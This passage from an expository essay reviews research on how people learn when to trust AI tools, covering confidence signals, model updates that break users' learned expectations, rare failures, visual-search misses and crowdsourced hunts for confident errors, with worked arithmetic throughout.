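The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right on half of the trials, and only its confidence indicated which half. Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four kinds of confidence signal. Someone who knew how a signal worked could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

| Signal | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
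|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust the AI above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected almost completely for confidence scores that were too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those who had the standard signal. With the reversed signal, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, participants began below chance because they assumed that high confidence meant it was probably right. Their accuracy averaged 69% late in the experiment, but 44% of them never learned the signal, which the researchers defined as at most 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn. By the end, the people who failed to learn the reversed signal mostly ignored the score, although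 it was as informative as the standard one.

### One update worked by hand

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how a person turns the AI's confidence *c* into a perceived probability *v* that the AI is right:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w·ln(c/(1 − c)).

The quantity ln(c/(1 − c)) is the *log-odds* of c, which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The number *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. The number *w* is sensitivity to the score. When w is negative, higher confidence makes the person trust the AI less.

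After each trial, the person compares the result *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v. The difference δ = g − v is the prediction error, and the two numbers change in proportion to it:

- new b = b + α_b·δ
- new w = w + α_w·δ·ln(c/(1 − c))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised in 1972 to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome. The learning rates α_b and α_w set how much a surprise changes the learner's estimates. Li and Steyvers estimated these rates separately for trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

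According to the model, participants began on average with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose someone in the overconfident group sees an answer with 70% confidence, whose log-odds are 0.85. The right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85, or about 1.18, which gives v = 77%. The AI is wrong, so δ is −0.77. For wrong answers in this group, the learning rates averaged 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Baseline trust b therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.77, from 0.60 to 0.25, and sensitivity w falls by 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85, from 0.69 to 0.66.

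The same person now thinks an answer the AI reports with 70% confidence has a 69% chance of being right. The one mistake has also lowered their trust at other confidence levels, from 65% to 56% for answers with 50% confidence and from 89% to 84% for answers with 90%. The drop at 90% is unjustified, because this AI was nearly always right at that level. Later right answers at high confidence correct the drop by raising w. After 50 trials, average baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. With those values, a person starts to trust the AI at about 66% confidence, still below the best cutoff of 75%.

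In the model, people who learned the reversed signal adjusted w at a rate of 0.50 when the AI was wrong, while those who didn't learn it adjusted w at 0.015. From the same starting values, a wrong answer with 80% confidence would lower a learner's sensitivity from 0.69 to about 0.12 and a non-learner's only to about 0.67. The rates don't explain why some people barely responded to the errors. The model predicted 75% of participants' individual decisions, compared with 50% by chance.

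### Better trust without better decisions

Li and Steyvers asked people only to judge the AI, but a user also has to deal with the cases it gets wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an older experiment in which 72 people predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a program that was 83 or 84% accurate. Some participants also saw a reliable confidence score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the program was right about similar people.

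The score helped participants trust the program more when it was more likely to be right, but their final predictions became no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think better decisions may depend on whether the person knows something that makes up for the program's errors. In Bansal and colleagues' game, participants could always make up for them by using the "compute" button, which always gave the right answer.

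### Beliefs that don't move

People also often leave their stated opinion of a tool unchanged after seeing how it did. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 AI answers, ten on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about pictures. After every answer, participants learned whether it was right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and it moved by less than five points in 76.4%.

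Part of this may be reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare people's reports with the belief that probability theory prescribes,

p = (S·p₀ + c)/(S + c + f),

where p₀ is the starting belief, *S* is the number of observations that the starting belief counts for, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should move to 73% after one right answer and to 64% after one wrong answer. Few people would bother to adjust a slider by three points. Participants were more likely to change their reports when a result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that a figure that doesn't move may reflect rounding or a change too small to report, as well as a failure to learn.

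When people changed their estimate of the AI's future accuracy at a task, they moved it about as far as the formula prescribes, but the average change over all trials was about half that. The first figure looks better because it leaves out everyone who ignored a result. Each estimate was also a single figure for the whole task, so a person could learn it well and still not know which questions about pictures the AI gets wrong.

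A visible mistake may instead make people discount the tool too widely. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") looked for this in an experiment where people could revise their estimates after an AI recommendation. The paper treats a recommendation as an obvious mistake in the participant's eyes if it contradicted an estimate the participant was nearly sure of and the participant hardly changed that estimate. After such a recommendation, participants revised their estimate on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But most of these cases involved people who rarely revised anything, and the difference became less clear after accounting for this.

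### When experts can learn a tool's errors

The players in these experiments were recruits with no special knowledge of the task. Errors were frequent, occurring on half of the trials in Li and Steyvers' experiment, and players got an immediate and certain result after every judgement. Professionals often lack both advantages. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the true answer arrives late or never.

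Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman studied professionals whose intuitions fail. When they explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they largely agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. In their account, it requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what happens next, and enough practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

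Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. People who predict the prices of individual shares meet neither, because any public sign of a future rise would already have changed the price.

Chess players who study fortresses with an engine are in a fairly good position by this standard. Blocked pawns and missing entry squares are visible, and a player can test a suspicion in minutes by playing the position out. In Go, a closed loop is an equally clear cue and its capture leaves no doubt about the error, but such captures are rare, so players get little practice. Structural biologists often wait a long time for an experiment, and the result can be ambiguous. Tests of the model of MAGE-A4 and RAD18 supported it even though it had the RAD18 segment the wrong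 way round.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environment* for settings where this happens. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Anyone who overrides a tool risks a milder version of this mistake. An expert who stops consulting a chess engine in all closed positions never sees which ones it would have judged correctly, so nothing corrects the belief that it is unreliable in all of them.

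Kahneman and Klein also observe that expertise is usually *fractionated*, meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. By the same reasoning, a grandmaster's command of chess doesn't guarantee skill at predicting an engine's errors. An expert's feeling of certainty isn't a good guide either, because people find it hard to tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones.

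Experts can sometimes see that an answer is wrong without any record of the tool's past errors, an advantage that Bansal and colleagues removed from their game. Klein stresses that recognising an anomalous case is a mark of expertise. Chess players already understood fortresses, so they only had to learn that the engine could score them as winning. That takes far fewer examples than discovering that kind of position from scratch.

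The nearest experimental evidence comes from speech translation. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on a question-answering game in which people learned what kinds of error a translation system makes. Fluent and intermediate speakers improved consistently, while those with basic skills struggled. People noticed missing content and garbled sounds most readily and had most trouble with errors about the topic. The better speakers may have learned more because someone who partly understands the original can catch an error without waiting for feedback. The participants were not professional translators, so the study is weak evidence of how fast specialists learn.

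*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that few earlier studies had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with a system.

### When a better tool makes the team worse

A user's knowledge of where a tool fails may not last, because developers keep changing their tools. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose program predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, so she now trusts the program where it fails.

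The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game. Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds, and after the first 75 its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. For a second group, Marvin's new errors were limited to kinds of objects it had already been getting wrong. It might, for instance, have failed on blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. For the third group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

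Players earned more after the second kind of update. After the third kind, they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new boundary. Their earnings dropped at the update and levelled off as they relearned.

An update can wipe out almost all of a player's earnings. A player who knows the original error boundary exactly accepts 80% of Marvin's answers and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. Suppose the new errors occur in 15% of rounds, all outside the old region, and the player doesn't adjust. The player now earns 4 cents in 65% of rounds, earns nothing in the 20% still overridden, and loses 16 cents in the other 15%. The average falls to 0.2 cents. If the new errors had all been inside the old region, the player would still have earned 3.2 cents without adjusting.

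A player who learned the new boundary at once would earn 3.4 cents per round, only 15 cents more over the remaining 75 rounds, while accepting one wrong answer costs 16 cents. The researchers chose these uneven stakes to imitate decisions in which errors have serious consequences, and the stakes make an incompatible update especially harmful.

### The compatibility score

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*:

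C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 850. The score depends on which 150 cases the new version gets wrong.

| Old right answers kept | New errors | Old errors repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 760 | 40 | 90 | 0.95 |
| 650 | 150 | 200 | 0.81 |

All three updates raise accuracy by five points. In the last row, the new version makes only new errors, and the score is still 0.81. Bansal and colleagues' formula gives 0 only if the new version fails on every case that the old one got right, although they write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new.

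The score also treats every case alike. Users can relearn forty new errors on one kind of object more easily than forty scattered ones, and an error matters less where they already distrusted the tool. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a *locally compatible* update, which keeps the tool right in every case where it was right and a particular user trusted it. Developers who serve thousands of people seldom know when each person trusts the tool, so the general score is the practical substitute.

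Ordinary training doesn't aim for compatibility. The researchers trained programs on 200 examples to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay a loan, then trained new versions on 5,000. They used two types of model for each task. The new version predicted better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

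They propose adding a penalty during training, so that the program minimises L + λD. L is the usual measure of error, D counts the same error only on cases the old version got right, and λ is the weight developers give to D. Raising λ from zero at first made the new versions more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The simulations tested modest prediction programs, and nobody played the game with the resulting programs.

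### Relearning real tools

Users could spot disordered regions by their appearance in AlphaFold 2's predictions, but appearance can mislead in AlphaFold 3's. Low pLDDT remains a useful warning in both. Patches to KataGo changed which loops it misjudged, but the broader description of its weakness still fit. Both examples suggest learning to recognize a tool's failures by signs tied to their causes, since surface details change more readily.

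People may not notice that relearning is necessary. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for a user's inability to see how an update has changed the reasoning behind a tool's answers. Users may accept the new version's answers because they are tired or assume that the latest version must be better. Their performance eventually recovers, but more slowly if they can't tell what changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the concern to changes outside the trained model, such as a recalibrated score or a redesigned interface. Recalibrating a confidence scale would mislead a biologist who has learned what 70 means on it, even if the predicted structures stayed the same.

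*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to make such changes visible. Participants watched a program move through a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The system then replaced the program with another ready-made one that agreed better with the corrections but could be better or worse at the task. Over five rounds, one group learned only that an update had happened. The other groups watched the old and new programs side by side on the same board, on a random board or on the board where their scores differed most.

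Although the researchers told participants that an update could make the program worse, they tended to assume that their corrections had helped. Seeing the board on which the two versions differed most significantly improved their ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed, particularly when it had harmed. The system could choose that board because it had the scoring rule and could calculate how well each program did. With a chess engine or AlphaFold, nobody can calculate the right answer for every case. A user can approximate this by keeping a set of cases with established answers, such as known fortresses or recently solved structures, and running both versions on it after each update.

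## Learning when failures are rare

Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game often met a wrong answer every few rounds, but someone who works with a strong tool may go months without seeing one. Suppose a failure region holds 1 case in 2,000, and the tool fails on 80% of the cases inside it. A failure then comes on average once in 2,500 cases, or once every 50 working days for a person who handles 50 cases a day.

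One failure is rarely enough to learn the error boundary. Even the simple boundary in the assembly-line game could take a player several losses to learn. If a professional needs five failures, learning the boundary takes about 250 working days, or a year. Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 came out eight months apart, so a new version can arrive before the user has finished learning the old one.

The number of failures a user meets also depends on luck. After 50 working days, about 37% of such users will have met no failure, 37% will have met one and 26% more than one. After 100 days, 14% will still have met none. These figures assume that cases arrive independently and that users notice every failure.

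### What a clean record rules out

A long run without failures is evidence that a tool is reliable, and a little algebra gives its strength. If the tool fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

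p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical *rule of three*, a user who has seen 3,000 cases and no failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,500 with the same confidence takes 7,500 cases without a failure, or 150 working days at 50 cases a day.

That bound applies to the tool's overall failure rate. To bound the rate inside a region, the user can count only the cases that fell there. When the number of those cases, n, is small, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than the approximation.

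| Clean cases inside the region | Upper bound on the failure rate there | Ordinary cases needed to meet that many | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 45% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 30 | about 10% | 60,000 | 1,200 |

A user who wrongly suspects a region therefore needs nearly five years of ordinary work to clear it. The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble those already seen. A hundred positions from one chess opening are weak evidence of the engine's judgement in other openings.

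### A model of uneven reliability

Some researchers use the term *jagged intelligence* for a tool that succeeds on one task and fails on another that looks much the same. The economist Gans (2026) built a mathematical model of this pattern in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The tool has the right answer at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answer wanders randomly between those points, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks. For a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

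ab/(a + b).

The error is zero at a known point and grows towards the middle of the gap. In a gap of 8 units, it is 4 × 4/8 = 2 in the middle and 7/8 one unit from either end. In a gap of 2 units, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is the *inspection paradox*: a random point is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more room.

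The size of the effect depends on how uneven the gaps are. Let CV be the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On average, a task lies in a gap 1 + CV² times as long as the average gap. For the bridge, CV is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. When the known points fall completely at random, CV is 1 and the factor is 2.

The paradox calls for a correction only to averages that count every gap equally, such as the score on a test with one question per topic. A test that samples tasks as often as users meet them already gives long gaps their full weight. Engine rating lists count positions as often as they arise in engine games, so they need no such correction, although a person's own games may contain a different mix of positions.

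Adding known points shrinks the gaps but doesn't make them more even. With twice as many pylons, the spans become 1 metre and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Developers can do better by choosing where the new points go. In the model, the benefit of splitting a gap in half is proportional to the square of its length, so a new pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span helps 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. David Wu added points inside a known gap when he started some of KataGo's training games from positions with loops.

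The model also lets us calculate the benefit of distrusting the tool only in some places. Let *q* be the squared error at which the tool stops being worth using, and suppose q = 1. The squared error on the bridge, averaged over the walk, is 6.8/6 = 1.13, so a user who can't tell the spans apart should not use the tool. (With the engineer's 5 metres, the average would be 0.83, which would favour using it.) A user who can see the pylons can rely on the tool along every short span and for about 1.2 metres at each end of the long ones. That covers 43% of the way, and the user benefits from the tool throughout that part.

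### How fast a user can learn the map

In practice users can't see the pylons. Gans therefore models a user who tests the tool on one task at a time and gets a noisy measurement of its error there. The user believes similar tasks have similar reliability, so they also use each result to update their estimates for similar tasks. The user always tests the task they are least certain about.

Let m_t be the largest uncertainty (measured as a variance) that remains anywhere on the line after *t* tests, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in one measurement. Once the uncertainty has fallen to the level of the noise, at test t₀, Gans proves that

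m_t ≤ 4σ²γ_t/(t − t₀).

Here γ_t is the most information that any t tests can give about the whole map. It grows faster when tasks differ in more ways and when reliability changes more abruptly between tasks. For one standard family of fairly rough maps, halving the bound takes about four times as many tests if tasks vary along three dimensions, and sixteen times as many if they vary along nine. So reliability is much easier to learn for a narrow workflow with a fixed format than for open-ended work.

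Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the inequality only guarantees that uncertainty won't exceed a certain level if the user tests well. That guarantee is weak for complicated tasks, which doesn't prove that learning them must be slow. The formula also leaves out how often a region comes up in ordinary work, because this user picks the tasks. Someone who waits for cases to arrive will meet a 1-in-2,000 region about once in 2,000 cases, so the result describes deliberate testing better than learning on the job.

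A cautious user may learn even less. Gans considers a user who relies on a tool only for tasks where even a pessimistic estimate of its error is acceptable, and who sees results only for those tasks. Suppose a developer improves the tool on tasks unlike any this user has tried. The user's beliefs don't change, so the user still doesn't rely on the tool for those tasks and gains nothing from the improvement. Gans calls this the *abstention trap*.

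The trap depends on two assumptions. The first is that an update never makes the tool worse on any task. Bansal and colleagues' retrained programs did get worse on some cases, and a user who expects such updates has good reason to avoid untested tasks. The second is that a test gives no information about tasks beyond a certain distance. If results carry over weakly to distant tasks, users may slowly escape the trap. Gans also shows that, within the model, a surprisingly good result on a familiar task lowers the estimated error on similar tasks, which can lead users to try the tool on them.

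The inspection paradox is more robust, since it needs only uneven gaps and tasks that arrive evenly along the line, although the exact factor of two requires random gaps. Two other features of the model fit these tools less well. The model's errors grow gradually towards the middle of a gap, so a user near the edge gets some warning, but one stone could transform KataGo's evaluation of a loop. The model's gaps also fall at random, whereas self-play misses particular kinds of position for reasons that people can understand. An expert who knows how a tool learned can therefore start with better guesses than Gans's user. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with users.

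### Rare targets go unnoticed

So far the learner has noticed every failure. Experiments on visual search suggest that people become worse at spotting things as those things become rarer, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the best-known study, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

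Two years later Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the result and offered a milder explanation. Twenty young adults searched 1,400 displays for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
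|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They answered about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a correct detection. When people could correct their answers, the rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real rise. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on each scan. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites later evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

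Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1 to 30% of displays to one with targets in 40 to 60%. They separated two possible sources of extra misses: changes in *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and changes in the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person demands before answering "present". Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. There was no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

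The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported the most extreme results, a pattern that can arise when journals favor striking findings. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the others lacked the necessary data.

Their most useful finding for people who use tools is that the shift toward answering "absent" was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Kahneman and Klein call for immediate feedback, and it works when errors are frequent. But when targets are rare, almost every result confirms that "absent" was right, so the feedback strengthens the habit that causes the misses.

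Few of these studies tested rates below 1%, but Stephen Mitroff analysed a screening game with rarer items. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. In the example of the 1-in-2,000 region, failures are even rarer, at 0.04% of cases.

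Researchers have struggled to reduce the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and enforced delays. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants with targets in 10% and 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

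The visual search experiments give reason to expect that a biologist who looks through hundreds of good AlphaFold models for a bad one will give the bad one too little scrutiny. Checking a tool's answers is not quite the same as visual search, but both can involve long stretches of finding nothing.

### Watching a reliable machine

Research on automation suggests the same thing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews experiments in which people monitored automated systems for faults. People were more likely to become complacent when the systems were highly reliable. In one experiment that varied reliability, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate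 the chance of an error.

*Understanding Is Key*, based on observations of signallers at work with a real automated system, only partly reproduced the laboratory results. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who seldom did mainly in how well they understood the automation, and less in how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood it better were content to leave it unmonitored for longer. That may be sensible if they knew where it fails, but the study doesn't establish that they did. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered about as much whether the automation was reliable or not, which is direct evidence against the laboratory results.

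*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) also cites studies in which people underestimated imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected machines to be flawless and took each mistake as proof of a worse problem. A user may therefore trust a tool too much until it first fails, then trust it too little.

Computer-aided detection combines rare targets with a fallible tool. In these experiments, people search mammograms for cancers while a program marks suspicious areas. *The message matters* (2024) summarises the results. People missed fewer cancers when the program marked them correctly, but when it failed to mark one, they missed more than people who had no program. The tool's failure left people without a warning and also made them look less carefully. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that presenting the aid as fallible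 helps people detect cancers.

Recent experiments with general-purpose AI confirm that people often accept wrong answers, but they don't isolate the effect of how rare errors are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which (62%) it got wrong. People who saw its output did much better on the questions it got right but no better on those it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more often than not. Errors were too common in this set for rarity to be the cause. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is designed to compare how much people bid to use a tool after seeing one, three or five errors.

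Much rarer errors would be expensive to study in a laboratory. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,500, a participant would have to judge about 12,500 answers to see five failures. At ten seconds each, that would take about 35 hours.

### Rare events learned from experience

Even a person who notices every failure may give failures too little weight. In experiments on *decisions from experience*, people learn the odds of a gamble by trying it instead of reading them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual designs. Participants see two buttons, each paying out at random from its own hidden set of outcomes. In one version, they sample both buttons freely and then make a single choice that counts. In another, every press counts, so they earn money while they learn. In a third, they also see what the other button would have paid.

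The second design is closest to daily work with a tool, where each accepted answer has consequences and also adds to the user's record. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learn this way consistently choose as if they gave too little weight to events that are less than 20% likely. People who read the odds instead tend to give rare events too much weight.

*Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* gives two explanations for why people underweight rare events. They may not have sampled enough to encounter one, or they may give more weight to recent and more common outcomes. Small samples alone can cause large errors. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,500, two thirds of users will have seen no failure after 1,000 cases and, going by experience, would estimate the rate as zero. The other third will have seen at least one, so they would estimate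 a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher, which is at least 2.5 times the true rate.

Rarity can't fully explain why people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, used gambles with two equally likely outcomes and found that people who learned from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, while people who read the odds did the opposite.

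These experiments used small gambles, so they apply to tools only by analogy. The analogy suggests that someone who has read that KataGo misjudges loops will take different precautions from an equally skilled player who has only played with it. Before the attacker exposed that weakness, years of practice with KataGo had given players little reason to worry.

### Does the average already count them?

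Rare failures may not be worth learning to spot. The tool's average accuracy already includes them, so a user who trusts the average loses little by never finding the region where they occur. This is true with Bansal and colleagues' stakes. Accepting an answer inside the 1-in-2,000 region loses 12 cents on average, because the player wins 4 cents a fifth of the time and loses 16 cents otherwise. Overriding the tool there would save those 12 cents once in every 2,000 cases, during which the tool earns about $80. That saving would justify almost no effort to find the region.

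Rare failures still matter when a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good. Suppose a tool is right 99.96% of the time, and a wrong answer loses 10,000 times what a right one gains. Over 2,500 cases, the user can expect to gain 2,499 units and lose 10,000, and would be better off without the tool. A user who knows where the tool fails and overrides it there keeps nearly all of the 2,499. Without overrides, the tool is worth using only if its accuracy exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. At 99.96% accuracy, the loss must be less than 2,499 times the gain.

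Losses that rise faster than the size of the error have a similar effect. Gans adds to the loss from an error a term proportional to its square, as when a large mistake brings a lawsuit and a small one only a correction. Average error doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from a few ruinous ones. The bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres has a lower average error than one with even spans of 7 metres, 1.13 against 1.17, but its worst stretches have larger errors. If the squared term has the same weight as the ordinary one, users with q below 3 do better on the even bridge.

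The reply also assumes that the user's cases are a fair sample of the cases behind the average, which is true for few people. A chess player who likes closed positions, or a laboratory that studies disordered proteins, may see as many cases from the region in a week as others see in years. If the region makes up 1 in 20 of a person's cases instead of 1 in 2,000, the tool fails them 4% of the time, a hundred times the published rate. Such a person at least learns quickly that the tool is unreliable there. Someone whose work changes direction is at greater risk, because a long record without failures in the old work is almost no evidence of how the tool will perform in the new.

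The average failure rate is least useful when someone steers towards the region where a system often fails. Kellin Pelrine could beat a KataGo bot repeatedly because he created the loops himself, so his chances did not depend on how often loops appear in ordinary games or how well the bot plays those games. Someone relying on a tool against such an opponent needs to know the failure rate inside that region.

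Even without an opponent, users can steer a system into a region where it fails. A chemist might score 10,000 candidate molecules with a program and keep only the top scorers. If 1 candidate in 2,000 falls in a region where the program gives a falsely high score 80% of the time, four bad candidates reach the shortlist. If only four good ones exist and the program finds them all, half of the shortlist is wrong, although the program misjudged only 0.04% of the candidates.

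## Finding failure regions on purpose and teaching them to others

The fastest way to learn about a failure region is to steer the tool into it on purpose. In the earlier example, the tool fails 80% of the time in a region that contains 1 in 2,000 cases. A user who suspects the region can make up thirty cases to fit it in an afternoon and see about 24 failures. Ordinary work would take years to supply thirty such cases. Collectors of chess fortresses work this way, and so did the researchers who trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

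Deliberate search can prove that a failure region exists and estimate how often the tool fails inside it. It can't show how often users will encounter the region, because the searcher chose the cases. Users can often measure that without knowing any right answers, by counting how many of their past cases fit the region's description. If none of 6,000 cases fit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2,000 on the region's share of their work.

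### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid members of the public to do this search in *Beat the Machine*, a system they described in 2011 and in a journal version in 2015. One program they tested scored web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could avoid appearing beside it. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the figure is 0.1% and the program is right about 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, 20,000 random pages would include about 20 with hate speech, and the program would miss about one of them. An inspector would have to read all 20,000 pages to find that miss, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the program had flagged.

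Inspectors usually save time by checking the pages where the program's confidence is lowest. They find many errors there, but those pages were already known to be doubtful. Attenberg and colleagues were looking for *unknown unknowns*, cases where a program is wrong and highly confident, and checking uncertain cases steers inspectors away from them.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the program got wrong. The first design failed because human judges took minutes or hours to check a page, so workers couldn't tell how they were doing. Attenberg and colleagues then showed workers the program's answer immediately. Workers began submitting harmless pages that the program had flagged, since those errors were easiest to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and disputing every answer. The final version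 had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and scaled the bonus to the program's confidence, so a mistake with 75% confidence earned less than one with 100%.

For comparison, inspectors checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the program's confidence scores. The program had misclassified 9% of these pages, compared with 27% of the pages from paid workers. For a second program, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and 25%. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that a program had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the inspectors found were near misses.

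Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found failure regions or isolated errors. They trained a new model only on the pages the workers found, and it classified held-out pages from the same set fairly well, which suggests that the errors had features in common. It did poorly on the pages the inspectors found, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error. But the workers' pages could also have had features in common because many came from the same few sites.

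*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, from 2019, describes a way to give searchers a better starting point by learning simple rules that approximate how a program reaches its confident answers. Each worker sees one rule and tries to find a case that breaks it. Experts can also use their knowledge of a field to search for failures. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that he had asked financial analysts to invent kinds of misconduct that past data did not contain. He argued that a program is limited to the data it has, while people can think of cases that are missing from it.

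### Grouping errors with slice discovery

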